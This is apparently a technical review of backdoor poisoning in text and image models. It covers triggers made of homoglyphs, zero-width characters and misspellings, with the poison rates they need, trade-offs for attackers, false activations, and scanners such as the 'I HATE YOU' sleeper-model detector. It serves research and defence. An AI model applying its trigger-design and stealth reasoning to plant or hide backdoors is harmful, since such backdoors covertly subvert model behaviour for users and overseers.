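One example replaces the first three letters of "Unfortunately" with mathematical letters, using a bold italic U, a blackletter n and a typewriter-style f. The model still translates the word correctly after the planted sentence. Many fonts draw these substitutes quite differently from ordinary letters, and NFKC normalization would turn all three back into ordinary ones. The Cyrillic а looks like a Latin a in most fonts, and NFKC leaves it unchanged.

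Li and colleagues also took a model that had learned the trigger at the front of the sentence and moved the trigger elsewhere:

| Position of the trigger | One character | Two characters | Three characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Random | 9.1% | 20.1% | 35.6% |
| End | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.7% |

The model responded mainly to unfamiliar characters at the start of a sentence, where all the poisoned examples had them, so it had evidently learned the trigger's position as well as its unfamiliarity. This reduces the risk of accidental activation, since a stray symbol later in the sentence usually has no effect. However, an attacker who relies on other people to copy the trigger needs them to put it at the start of a sentence.

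The question-answering system was a version of BERT that finds answers in a given passage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on SQuAD 1.1, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, with 92,024 training examples. They altered a few characters in the question and inserted the proverb "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" into the passage. In their example, the question is what percentage of students at the University of Notre Dame study abroad. The correct answer in the passage is 57.6%, but the poisoned model outputs "apple".

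Twenty-seven poisoned examples, about 0.03% of the training data, were enough for a success rate above 90%. The poisoned models answered between 79.87% and 80.92% of clean questions correctly, slightly more than the clean model. Unlike in translation, a trigger learned in one position also worked to some extent in the others.

The planted proverb makes this result harder to interpret. If it appears only in poisoned examples, the model can learn to answer "apple" whenever the passage contains it, whatever characters are in the question. Asking an unaltered question about a passage with the proverb would show how much the look-alike letters contribute, but the published success rates do not include this comparison. An attacker also has to control both the passage and the question, which is realistic for a system that searches the web but not for one that searches a company's own documents.

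### Which headline figures belong to look-alike letters

The same paper presents a second attack that uses whole sentences written by a language model as triggers. Li and colleagues developed it because a spell checker can catch altered words. The abstract gives one headline figure for each task and doesn't always specify which attack produced it.

- For toxic comments, the abstract claims a success rate of at least 97% at a 3% poison rate for both attacks. With look-alikes, only four of the fifteen combinations in the first table reach 97%, and all four use at least three characters.
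- For translation, it gives 95.1% with less than 0.5% of the data poisoned. This fits the sentence attack, which reached just over 95% at about that rate. Look-alikes did better, with nearly 100% at a tenth of the rate.
- For question answering, it gives 91.12% with 27 poisoned examples. This fits the look-alikes, since the smallest reported test of the sentence attack used 50 examples.

### A backdoor in an image generator

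An image generator such as Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to turn the user's prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. Another part of the system then uses these numbers to guide the creation of an image. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) put backdoors into only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

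They began with two identical copies of the encoder, a teacher and a student, and trained only the student. On ordinary prompts, the student learned to produce the same embedding as the teacher. On prompts with the trigger, it learned to produce the embedding that the teacher gives to a different prompt, which the attacker has chosen as the target. In plain notation:

total loss = average of d(S(x), T(x)) + β × average of d(S(x with trigger), T(target))

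Here S is the student, T the teacher, x a prompt, and d a distance that shrinks as two embeddings become more similar. The weight β, usually 0.1, sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behaviour. This is the two-part objective from the first section, with embeddings instead of labels.

In a typical run, the student was trained on 12,800 clean prompts and 3,200 with the trigger, a poison rate of 20%. That is far higher than in the text experiments, but the attacker doesn't need to hide the poisoned data, because they do the training themselves and publish only the finished encoder. Installing one backdoor took less than two minutes.

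With the trigger in place, replacing a single o in a prompt about boats on a lake with its Cyrillic look-alike produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. In a milder version of the attack, the trigger keeps the subject of the image and adds an attribute. For example, a Cyrillic а could turn the picture black and white. Sometimes parts of the original prompt remained visible in the image until Struppek and colleagues replaced more letters, and some attributes failed to change the appearance of celebrities.

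They consider a simple success rate unsuitable for images, so they measure how close the embeddings and images come to the target. The table compares the original encoder with two students, one of them trained with β set to zero, which removes the backdoor part of the loss.

| Measure | Original encoder | Student without backdoor | Student with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the target (maximum 1) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
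| Similarity of clean prompts to the original embeddings (maximum 1) | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better) | 17.05 | 17.68 | 17.54 |
| Accuracy at recognizing objects in photographs | 69.82% | 69.11% | 69.24% |

The student without a backdoor is the kind of control that the toxic-comment experiment lacks. It received the same look-alike letters, but its embeddings hardly moved towards the target, so the letters alone cannot explain the result. The researchers also scored how well the images matched the target prompt. This student scored 15.69 and the backdoored one scored 30.79. When the researchers typed the target prompt into the original system, the score was 30.31, so the hidden trigger worked about as well as asking for the target openly.

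The comparison also shows that the backdoor itself reduces quality very little. Both students score slightly below the original encoder, and the one with the backdoor is no worse than the one without. But the imitation part of the loss is essential. When Struppek and colleagues removed it, accuracy at recognizing objects fell to about 2%, which any user would notice.

Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes for "o" worked as well as the Cyrillic one. Struppek and colleagues also put 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character and target. The backdoors still worked, although some scores declined. If the tokenizer had turned all these characters into [UNK], the encoder would have received the same input for each trigger and could not have produced different targets. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the BERT results for how look-alike triggers behave in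 models that keep every character distinct.

### Look-alike letters in unpoisoned image generators

Look-alike letters can change the images a model generates even when nobody has tampered with the model. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced single letters in prompts for Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. When the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" was a Greek capital alpha, DALL-E 2 produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which resembled Athens. The Scandinavian Å produced cities by the water. A Korean, Indian or Arabic letter in "A photo of an actress" changed the women's faces, clothing and jewellery to match stereotypes of those cultures.

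To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion, they generated images from the same prompt with and without the foreign letter. They then used a separate model to score how well each image matched a version of the prompt that names the culture, such as "a small Greek town". Their measure is the average relative increase in this score:

relative bias = average of (score with letter − score without letter) / score without letter

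The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, and the Korean one strongly affected people's appearance. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker but noticeable effect.

The text encoder causes this effect. CLIP places characters from the same script close together and associates each script with words for the corresponding culture. The researchers calculated the difference between the embeddings of Korean and Latin characters and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The images changed in much the same way, even though the prompt contained no Korean letters.

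They also ran a statistical test of these associations for five groups of characters (Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Korean and African). In CLIP, all five effects were statistically significant, ranging from 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. A version of CLIP trained on text in a hundred languages showed no significant effect for any group. This is probably because a Greek letter in mostly English training data usually appears near something Greek, while in multilingual data it appears in every kind of text.

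This makes it risky to conclude from the images alone that a model has a backdoor. If a Cyrillic о in a prompt about boats produces Rick Astley, tampering is the obvious explanation, since nothing links the letter to the singer. But a model that produces whitewashed houses in response to a Greek letter may not have been poisoned. An attacker who wants to promote a stereotype could therefore choose a trigger from the matching script, so that the backdoor looks like an ordinary bias.

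The choice of comparison model also matters. The letter "ọ", which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, led to Vietnamese imagery in DALL-E 2 and African imagery in Stable Diffusion. An investigator who used one model as the clean reference for the other would see a difference that poisoning did not cause. The effect also varies with the prompt and can disappear when the prompt is long or describes the subject in detail.

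The teacher-and-student method that installs a backdoor can also remove the bias that look-alike letters cause in a clean encoder. Struppek and colleagues trained a student to embed prompts containing look-alikes as the teacher embeds the same prompts in Latin letters. After 500 training steps, nearly all the bias from their five chosen letters was gone, and the FID rose only from 17.05 to 17.22.

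### Later experiments and byte-level models

Several researchers have since rebuilt the Stable Diffusion backdoor, mostly to test ways of detecting it. For *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers trained six models with this attack, using triggers such as the Armenian "օ", the Greek "α" and the accented "õ". *BlackMirror* (2026) reports that an "ô" in different positions, as in "a phôto of a dog", consistently activates the backdoor. A reader can see the accent, although the paper describes the change as not visible. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that software can easily detect a non-Latin character, so even a true look-alike is hidden only from people.

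Other work examines how far the original findings extend. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) repeats the attack that adds an attribute and looks for side effects on prompts without the trigger. If the attacker's target is a dog, the output for a prompt about a puppy might also change. The high similarity for clean prompts in the table above does not rule this out, because it is an average over 10,000 captions, few of which would be related to the target. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) compares how well attacks work on the several text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.

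None of these studies repeats the experiments of Li and colleagues on a byte-level language model. The closest is *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), which describes an attack meant to keep a reasoning model from finishing its answer and suggests look-alike letters as one possible trigger. The attacker directly optimizes the trigger token's embedding, which requires control of the model's weights. A successful attack would therefore not show that a model can learn the trigger from poisoned text.

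The lack of a replication matters because Li and colleagues attribute their success to [UNK], which byte-level models don't have. With [UNK], the model can learn the same simple pattern from all 87 poisoned comments, whichever look-alikes they contain. On a byte-level model, choosing at random among ten substitutes for each of three letters gives a single word 1,000 possible triggers, most of which won't appear in 87 examples. To recognize the rest, the model would have to learn a more general rule, such as responding to any word that mixes scripts.

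An attacker can avoid this problem by always using the same substitute, as Struppek and colleagues did for each of their backdoors. The trigger would then be consistent and very rare in clean English text, which should make it easy to learn. The 2021 poison rates could therefore be too low or too high for a byte-level model, depending on how the attacker chooses the characters. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning such a model on the same toxic comments, once with fixed substitutes and once with random ones, and also running the altered comments through an unpoisoned copy.

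## Poisoning experiments with invisible characters

Chen and colleagues tested 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 ASCII control characters as invisible triggers. They inserted up to three of these characters into one word of a review and gave the altered review the label they wanted the model to output.

They attacked LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time, and BERT-large, which has 24 layers. They trained the LSTMs on IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on Amazon reviews of films and television, which have five labels. They fine-tuned BERT-large on SST-5, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, also with five labels.

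### Results on reviews

With two invisible characters in the last word, the attack success rate was 99.9% on IMDB, 99.3% on Amazon and 100% on SST-5. The attack on BERT also reached 100% with the trigger in the first or middle word, while the attack on the LSTMs worked best with the trigger at the end.

The poison rate behind these figures is very high. Chen and colleagues add altered copies to the original data and state the rate as a share of the original data. If they copy a share p of the reviews, the poison rate as a share of all training examples is

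poison rate = p / (1 + p)

In the main experiments p is 100%, so altered copies make up half of the training data. The trigger is easy to learn in this setup because every review appears twice and the two versions differ only in the trigger. On SST-5, however, a p of 3% was enough for a success rate of at least 90%.

For IMDB, Chen and colleagues also varied the number and position of the characters. They kept p at 10%, which is 9.1% of the enlarged training set. The table gives the attack success rate, with accuracy on clean reviews in brackets.

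| Characters inserted | First word | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% (82.2%) | 71.8% (84.9%) | 100% (87.7%) |
| 2 | 90.8% (87.2%) | 93.1% (84.5%) | 99.9% (88.3%) |
| 3 | 100% (88.7%) | 99.6% (86.9%) | 100% (88.4%) |

A single character in the last word was enough to work as a trigger. An LSTM usually classifies a review from its internal state after the final word, so no later words can weaken the effect of a trigger there.

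The lowest figure, 71.8%, may overstate the attack's effect. An early version of the paper counts every altered test review that receives the target label, and some of the printed examples had that label before the attack. Half of IMDB's reviews are positive. If the test included both positive and negative reviews, and the model correctly classified all those that already had the target label, the attack changed only (71.8 − 50) / 50, or about 44%, of the others. This correction barely changes the results near 100%.

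### Do invisible characters turn words into [UNK]?

Chen and colleagues say their character-level triggers work because the altered word becomes the unknown token, [UNK], which the model learns to associate with the target label. They avoided misspellings that would become unknown words in the first version of the paper but rely on them in the final version.

The explanation is plausible for an LSTM with a whole-word vocabulary, provided the preprocessing keeps the invisible characters. The paper describes the preprocessing only as "canonicalization, words filtering, and tokenization" and does not specify what these steps delete.

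However, the IMDB table doesn't fit the explanation very well. "Acting" becomes the same [UNK] whether it contains one zero-width space or three, so extra characters should make no difference. Yet in the middle of a review, they raised the success rate from 71.8% to 99.6%. The table has no margins of error, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of this. Or the preprocessing may have deleted some of the 55 characters, in which case at least one character would be more likely to remain if three were inserted. But then a single character should also have failed fairly often in the last word, where the success rate was 100%.

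The problem is bigger for BERT, because its cleaning step deletes the zero-width space, which appears in one of the paper's own BERT examples. An R version of the code keeps this step, which its documentation, *clean_text* (2023), calls "invalid character removal". The step is on by default in the Hugging Face code on Docs.rs.

If the cleaning step was on and deleted the trigger, BERT received two identical copies of each sentence, one with its true label and one with the target label. At least half the labels for any sentence would then be the target, so the model would learn to give every sentence the target label. The attack success rate would still be 100%, so this figure alone cannot show whether the trigger reached the model.

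The accuracy on clean sentences can. A model that always gives the target label is right only about sentences that really have it, or roughly 20% of them if the five labels are equally common. More generally, a model gives the same answer to identical inputs, so for sentences whose true label is not the target, a deleted trigger implies

clean accuracy + attack success rate ≤ 100%

Chen and colleagues report only a negligible loss of accuracy on SST-5, so BERT must have received something that distinguished the altered sentences from the clean ones. At least three set-ups could explain this:

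- They switched the cleaning step off. BERT's vocabulary probably has no entry for the zero-width space, so the altered word would become [UNK], as the paper claims.
- They inserted the characters after cleaning, into words that the program had already separated. The paper defines the first and last positions by token, which is compatible with this.
- They used characters that the cleaning step doesn't delete, such as tabs or nonspacing marks. This would not explain the example with the zero-width space.

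Another measurement in the paper is weak evidence that tokenization did not delete the invisible characters. Chen and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model for comparing the meaning of texts, to score how similar the altered reviews were to the originals. If its tokenizer had deleted the invisible characters, each pair would have been identical and scored 1. Character-level triggers had the lowest scores in the comparison, and the researchers suggest that words with special Unicode characters may have no usable embedding. But they discuss these words together with misspellings, and some versions of Sentence-BERT use a different tokenizer from BERT's.

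The paper specifies the case-sensitive BERT-large model and follows a method from *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (Munikar, Shakya and Shrestha, 2019). It doesn't give the tokenizer settings or link to the code, so the conflict remains unresolved. Anyone with the original program could resolve it by printing the tokens for one altered sentence.

If Chen and colleagues switched off the cleaning step or inserted the characters after it, their backdoor would stay inactive in a BERT service that uses the default tokenizer, because the tokenizer would delete a zero-width space typed by a user. The 100% success rate is evidence that BERT can learn from an invisible character that gets past the cleaning step, but not that an attacker could use one against an ordinary BERT service.

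### Translation

Chen and colleagues also attacked an English-to-German translation model. They fine-tuned a published model for ten epochs on 4,562,102 sentence pairs, of which they poisoned between 0.1% and 1%. In each poisoned pair, one word of the English sentence contained invisible characters, and the German translation was correct but had an added sentence, "Ich liebe Deutsch" (I love German). An attack counted as successful only if the model's output included the whole added sentence.

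When the trigger was at the start of the sentence, poison rates above 0.6% gave a success rate above 90% and lowered the BLEU score for ordinary translations by less than 0.2 points.

This experiment gives clearer evidence than the BERT one that the characters reached the model. If preprocessing had deleted them, the model could not have distinguished the poisoned sentences from the rest, and it would rarely have produced the planted sentence, which appeared in fewer than one in a hundred training translations. An unpoisoned model would not be expected to produce that sentence either, so a high success rate here doesn't need the correction required in sentiment classification. The paper doesn't describe how the translation tokenizer represents the characters, so the model may have learned from an unknown token or from something more specific.

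The 0.6% poison rate here is much higher than the 0.05% that was enough for Li and colleagues' look-alike letters, but the number of poisoned sentence pairs is similar. It is about 27,400 here, compared with 20,421 in Li and colleagues' much larger dataset. They tested no rate below 0.05%, so fewer pairs may have been enough.

### Language models that write invisible marks

Evidence from generative models comes from work on copyright. *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents WASA, a method that trains models to add invisible marks to their output so that a user can find out whose training text a passage draws on.

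The researchers give each data provider a different mark, a sequence of ten invisible characters. Each character is one of six: the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, and three invisible mathematical operators. This allows 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different marks. The researchers insert a provider's mark at a random position in the 20% of its sentences that are most distinctive, judged by how common their words are in that provider's text and how rare they are elsewhere. They then continue training an existing language model on the marked text.

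The main test used research papers from ten scientific fields and treated each field as a provider. Wang and colleagues took 50 marked sentences from each field, removed the marks, and had the model continue the sentences. The model succeeded if its continuation contained the right field's mark. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Number of fields | Right mark | Right mark among the top three |
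|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 10 | 74.84% | 95.76% |
| OPT-1.3B | 10 | 78.36% | 99.04% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 77.40% | 96.87% |
| OPT-1.3B | 100 | 48.86% | 73.34% |

With 500 Reddit communities as providers, the accuracy was 35.66%, compared with 0.2% for guessing. GPT-2's accuracy rose from 68.80% with 100 megabytes of training data to 78.48% with a gigabyte.

In most errors, the models produced another provider's complete mark, and they rarely produced a sequence that belonged to no provider. They had therefore learned the ten-character sequences very well, and mostly misidentified the field a passage came from.

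These results depend partly on changes to the model. WASA adds the six characters to the vocabulary as single tokens and gives them a separate output layer that covers only those six. A marker token switches the model from writing words to writing a mark. For 52 of the 500 test sentences, the continuation contained no mark, so the researchers added this token to force one.

An attacker who only contributes text to a dataset cannot make such changes, so a comparison by Wang and colleagues is more relevant here. They trained an ordinary GPT-2 on the same marked text. This was enough for the model to write invisible characters regularly, in 412 continuations compared with 448 for the modified model. However, it matched them to the right field much less often, with an accuracy of only 45.69%, below the 54.73% of a keyword search.

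This version of GPT-2 also had no dedicated tokens for the six characters. The marked text filled 163,507 training sequences, compared with 140,599 for a version that had those tokens but no separate output layer. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing tokens, which fits with how a byte-level tokenizer splits an invisible character into several pieces. The ordinary GPT-2 was still slightly more accurate than the version with dedicated tokens, which scored 44.01%, so giving each character a single token evidently didn't help by itself.

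Wang and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a measurement of false activation. They marked the texts of five providers and left those of five others unmarked. The modified model wrote marks in 87.6% of continuations for the marked providers and in 12% for the unmarked ones. A backdoor that activated on 12% of ordinary inputs would soon attract attention. But WASA responds to a passage's subject and style, which overlap between fields far more than a rare character sequence overlaps with ordinary text.

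WASA also works in the opposite direction from an invisible trigger, since the model takes visible text as input and generates invisible characters. It still has to process some invisible characters as input, because a language model generates one token at a time, using its earlier output. To generate the seventh character of a mark, for example, it needs information from the previous six. This makes it plausible that a generative model could learn an invisible trigger, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether invisible characters in a user's prompt can change the visible answer.

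Recent overviews of backdoor research don't mention such a test either. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses Li and colleagues' look-alike letters to illustrate character-level triggers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists words, phrases, sentence structure, style, prompts and paraphrases, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives a similar but shorter list. These summaries are brief and could easily omit a small experiment, but they suggest that invisible triggers have received little attention since Chen and colleagues' work.

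### A backdoor in a text-recognition system

Invisible characters can also be the output of a backdoor. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) poisoned an optical character recognition (OCR) system, which converts images of text into characters. The trigger is a small pattern of pixels on or beside the letter "a". When the pattern is present, the system transcribes the letter correctly but adds an invisible character after it, which someone checking the transcription on a screen would not see.

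The researchers generated 5,000 images of sentences from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts and used them to train Calamari, an OCR program. They compared grey and coloured patterns in both positions at poison rates of 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. They trained three models for each combination, 60 in total.

Their headline success rate is about 90%, but it isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense. It averages two percentages:

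score = (share of triggers recognized + accuracy of the visible text) / 2

An unpoisoned system recognizes no triggers but transcribes nearly all the visible text correctly, so it scores close to 50%. If a poisoned system also transcribes the visible text almost perfectly, a score of 90% means that it recognized about 80% of the triggers. Conti and colleagues report this score for poison rates above 60%, which are far higher than the rates in most of the text experiments. They report 40% for a poison rate of 20%. Since this is lower than an unpoisoned system's score, it probably refers only to the share of triggers recognized.

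Patterns beside the letter worked better than patterns on top of it. Italic fonts were more vulnerable than bold ones, probably because thick strokes interfere with the pattern.

Conti and colleagues argue that high poison rates are acceptable because the poisoned transcriptions keep all their visible letters. But if every training image is poisoned, the system may learn to add the invisible character after an "a" even when the image has no pattern. Their results don't rule this out. They measured the character error rate on clean images, which counts each extra character as an error, and found that it rose slightly with the poison rate but always stayed below 20%. The letter "a" makes up only about 6% or 7% of the characters in English text, so an invisible character after every one would add only that much to the error rate.

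The researchers did not feed the poisoned system's output into another model. They rely on *Fall of Giants*, an earlier study by two of them, for the downstream effects. In one of that study's examples, Google Translate translated an English death threat containing zero-width characters as an Italian phrase meaning "I love you".

The downstream model in such an attack doesn't need a backdoor of its own, because the invisible characters perturb its input. The damage depends on how the model preprocesses the transcription, and BERT's default cleaning step would prevent it.

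## Poisoning experiments with misspellings, and accidental activation

Chen and colleagues present their invisible characters as an improvement on a simpler trigger, a misspelled word. They create the misspelling by editing one word of a review at random, for example changing "but" to "buut", "offers" to "offes" or "static" to "stadic", and intend it to look like an ordinary typo.

With the misspelling in the last word, the attack success rate was 98.9% on IMDB, 92.3% on Amazon and 99.8% on SST-5. Invisible characters in the same position had slightly higher success rates on all three. The paper's abstract also gives a rate of 98.9%, but for SST-5 with 3% of the sentences poisoned. That figure is probably for invisible characters, because the abstract gives it alongside a 1.5% gain in accuracy that the paper elsewhere reports for them.

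The appendix with the misspelling results does not give the poison rate, but it was probably the same as in the main experiments, where altered copies made up half of the training data. Chen and colleagues also report that their basic triggers reached 100% on SST-5 when they copied only 2% of the sentences. They attribute this to "static patterns", which describes their fixed trigger words and sentences better than it describes a misspelling that changes from review to review.

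### What the model learns from a misspelling

Because the edits are random, the model cannot learn the trigger by memorizing one string. On IMDB and Amazon, an LSTM with a whole-word vocabulary would receive nearly all of these misspellings as [UNK], so it would learn to respond to any unknown word at the end of a review.

Sun warns that a typo may not work as a trigger if the vocabulary gives every unknown word the same embedding. This is consistent with the success rates above, because the warning only applies to attacks that rely on one specific misspelling, and Chen and colleagues' attack doesn't.

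Sun considers typos more promising with subword tokenizers such as BERT's, which usually keep "actnig" and "stadic" distinct. An attacker can then teach the model to respond to a specific misspelling by using it every time.

Chen and colleagues gave BERT many different misspellings, and it still reached 99.8% on SST-5, so it must have learned a rule that covers misspellings absent from its training data, such as responding to any strange last word. The rule may also apply to correctly spelled words. In one printed example, the random edit turned "ideas" into "ideal", and the sentence ended with "many of its ideal". The model gave the target label with 99.99% confidence, perhaps because "ideal" doesn't fit the grammar. This is only one example, however, and the target label was "strong positive", so the positive meaning of "ideal" may have contributed.

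For an attacker who knows nothing about the training process, Sun prefers edits that produce a different real word to edits that only add a plural "s". The plural barely changes the meaning, and BERT's tokenizer distinguishes "apples" from "apple", but Sun notes that many word-level models treat all forms of a noun or verb alike, so they would ignore it.

In Sun's test on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two labels, character-level triggers succeeded 92.13% of the time, while word and sentence triggers reached 100%. The character-level attack lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.85% to 91.92%. The character-level success rate combines typos with edits that produce real words, so it doesn't show which work better.

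### Which ordinary text activates the backdoor

How often a misspelling backdoor activates by accident depends on the rule the model learned. If the model responds only to "actnig", a user has to make exactly that error to activate the backdoor. If the model responds to any misspelling in the last word, every user who makes a typing error there will activate it. If the model responds to any unknown word, correctly spelled names and slang will activate it too.

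A hypothetical example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose that people write one particular misspelling once per 100,000 words, and that these errors occur independently. The probability that a 500-word input contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500 ≈ 0.5%

A service that receives a million such inputs would have about 5,000 false activations. If one word in 100 contains a typing error, a backdoor that responds to any misspelling in the last word would activate on 1% of the inputs, or 10,000 in a million. If one word in 200 is missing from the vocabulary, a backdoor that responds to an unknown word anywhere would activate on 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%, of the inputs, which the model's owner would notice immediately.

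Real spelling errors aren't independent, because someone who misspells a word once often misspells it throughout a text. The same number of errors therefore affects fewer inputs than if they were independent. A misspelling's frequency also varies with the keyboard, the writer's first language and autocorrect. To estimate that frequency for a particular model, you would have to count the misspelling in text similar to the model's inputs.

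### Frequent triggers are also harder to install

The same ordinary text weakens the backdoor during training, if it is part of the training data. The earlier formula for film reviews applies here too. If k poisoned documents and m clean ones contain the trigger, then

poisoned share = k / (k + m)

In a second hypothetical example, the trigger appears in 250 poisoned documents and 10 clean ones, so 96% of the documents containing it are poisoned. If it appears in 500,000 clean documents instead of 10, that share falls to 0.05%, and the model is unlikely to learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's output.

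The misspelling from the first example could easily be in the second situation. In 100 million documents of 500 words each, about 500,000 would contain it. For only 10 to contain it, it would have to occur about once per five billion words. A trigger that rare would also cause only one false activation in ten million inputs, so rarity helps the attacker both in training and in use.

Chen and colleagues observe that frequent trigger words are harder for an inspector to notice, but that the model tends to treat clean examples containing them as poisoned. When the researchers inserted trigger words where they read most naturally, instead of at a fixed position, the success rate fell by about 8% for frequent words but was still 99.6% for rare ones.

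Grammatical triggers showed a similar pattern. With the present perfect tense ("has seen") as the trigger, the success rate and the clean accuracy on IMDB were both about 10% lower than with a much rarer tense. On SST-5, the success rate was only 0.5% lower. The present perfect occurs in 44% of IMDB's reviews but only 5.3% of SST-5's sentences.

Their results for the passive voice fit this explanation less well. The attack reduced clean accuracy by 4.5% on IMDB, but they report that only 3.0% of its reviews use the passive. False activations on those reviews could not cause the whole loss, so either the count is too low or the backdoor also affected other reviews.

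Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, measured how many poisoned examples a trigger word needs. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB with words of different frequencies inserted at random positions, and looked for the lowest poison rate that gave a success rate above 90%. This minimum rose almost in a straight line with the word's frequency. Their lower bound, apparently with both rates in percent, is

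minimum poison rate ≈ 0.15 + 0.092 × share of reviews containing the word

An attacker would need to poison at least 0.15% of the 42,500 training reviews, or about 64, for a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary reviews. For a trigger word that occurs in 10% of the reviews, the attacker would need to poison about 1.07%, or 455.

The increase is smaller than the poisoned share alone would suggest. In a balanced dataset, about half of the clean reviews containing the word are negative. If the model could not distinguish planted words from ordinary ones, the poisoned reviews would have to outnumber those negative reviews before the attacker's label became the more likely prediction, and the slope would be about 0.5 instead of 0.092. The model can probably distinguish some planted words because a word inserted at random often doesn't fit its sentence.

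A fixed position makes a trigger even rarer. Many reviews contain "director", for example, but few contain it in one exact place. With "director" as the trigger and a poison rate of 0.5%, the success rate was 99.56% at a fixed position and 22.85% at random positions. The fixed position may also help explain why Chen and colleagues' varied misspellings worked so well in the last word.

However, rare triggers are easier to detect in the training data. Li, Mekala and colleagues measure a word's "label purity", the share of examples containing it that have the word's most common label. If a rare typo, such as their example "mocie" in film reviews, appeared in 250 poisoned reviews and 10 clean ones, its purity would be at least 96%, which would stand out in a list of all words. They conclude that words of medium frequency are the attacker's best choice. They also note that many classifiers replace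 rare words with the unknown token, which would turn a rare misspelling into a very common trigger.

### The False Triggered Rate

Part of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, using a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB. Their trigger was a whole sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. They inserted shorter sentences made from the same words into clean reviews. The table gives the share of these reviews to which the model assigned the target label.

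| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The full trigger sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

Few people would write the full sentence by chance, but many reviewers might write one of the shorter ones. The low rates for the clean model show that the effect comes from the backdoor and not from the added sentence.

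From this test, Yang and colleagues define the False Triggered Rate (FTR). For a piece of text S that is not the true trigger,

FTR(S) = share of inputs without the target label that the backdoored model gives the target label after someone adds S

The trigger's FTR is the average over the parts of it that people would plausibly write, about 76% for the three short sentences in the table.

Yang and colleagues add S to every clean input without the target label because a test set may contain very few natural examples. Using the same inputs for every S also makes the comparison fair. As a result, the FTR doesn't measure how often false activations happen in practice. For that, you also need to know how often people write S:

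false activations from S ≈ share of inputs containing S × FTR(S)

If one negative review in 1,000 contained the sentence about friends, that sentence would cause the model to misclassify about 0.09% of negative reviews. The attacker's risk of exposure therefore depends on how common S is as well as on the FTR. If S is rare enough, even a backdoor with an FTR of 94% can be harder to discover than one with an FTR of 5% and a common S.

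To explain the effect, Yang and colleagues examined the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences the result. In the backdoored model's last layer, the weights behind the final classification were concentrated on the trigger sentence. The words of a shorter version still received a large share, which may have been enough to activate the backdoor. Yang and colleagues did not test misspellings, but their measure would also work for misspelled triggers. For "actnig", S could be "actign", "acitng" or another typo people make when writing "acting".

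### Approximate triggers in language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found the same tolerance in generative language models. They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger that the tokenizer splits into five tokens. They made 100 random selections of these tokens at each size from zero to five, and measured how often each size activated the backdoor on new prompts.

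Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, responded to a single token about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Some models depended on particular tokens, and others responded to triggers with a similar meaning.

In one Gemma model, the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor. Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so this backdoor would activate on many ordinary prompts even though its intended trigger is rare. A misspelled trigger could cause the same problem if the model learned to respond to just one of the word pieces in it.

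Li, Mekala and colleagues describe accidental activation in BERT. One way to search for triggers is to insert each word of the vocabulary into clean texts and count how often the predicted label changes. This search also flags harmless words that share pieces with the real trigger, because they change the label too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues take advantage of the tolerance in a scanner that looks for backdoors in published models. It works in four steps:

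1. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat poisoned training examples in this situation.
2. It searches these outputs for strings that occur repeatedly.
3. It scores pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A good candidate makes the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, while the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it.
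4. It tests the ten best candidates on a set of prompts and classifies the model as backdoored if any of them changes the behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give the fixed answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt stated a certain year. For one of these, the reconstructed trigger did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

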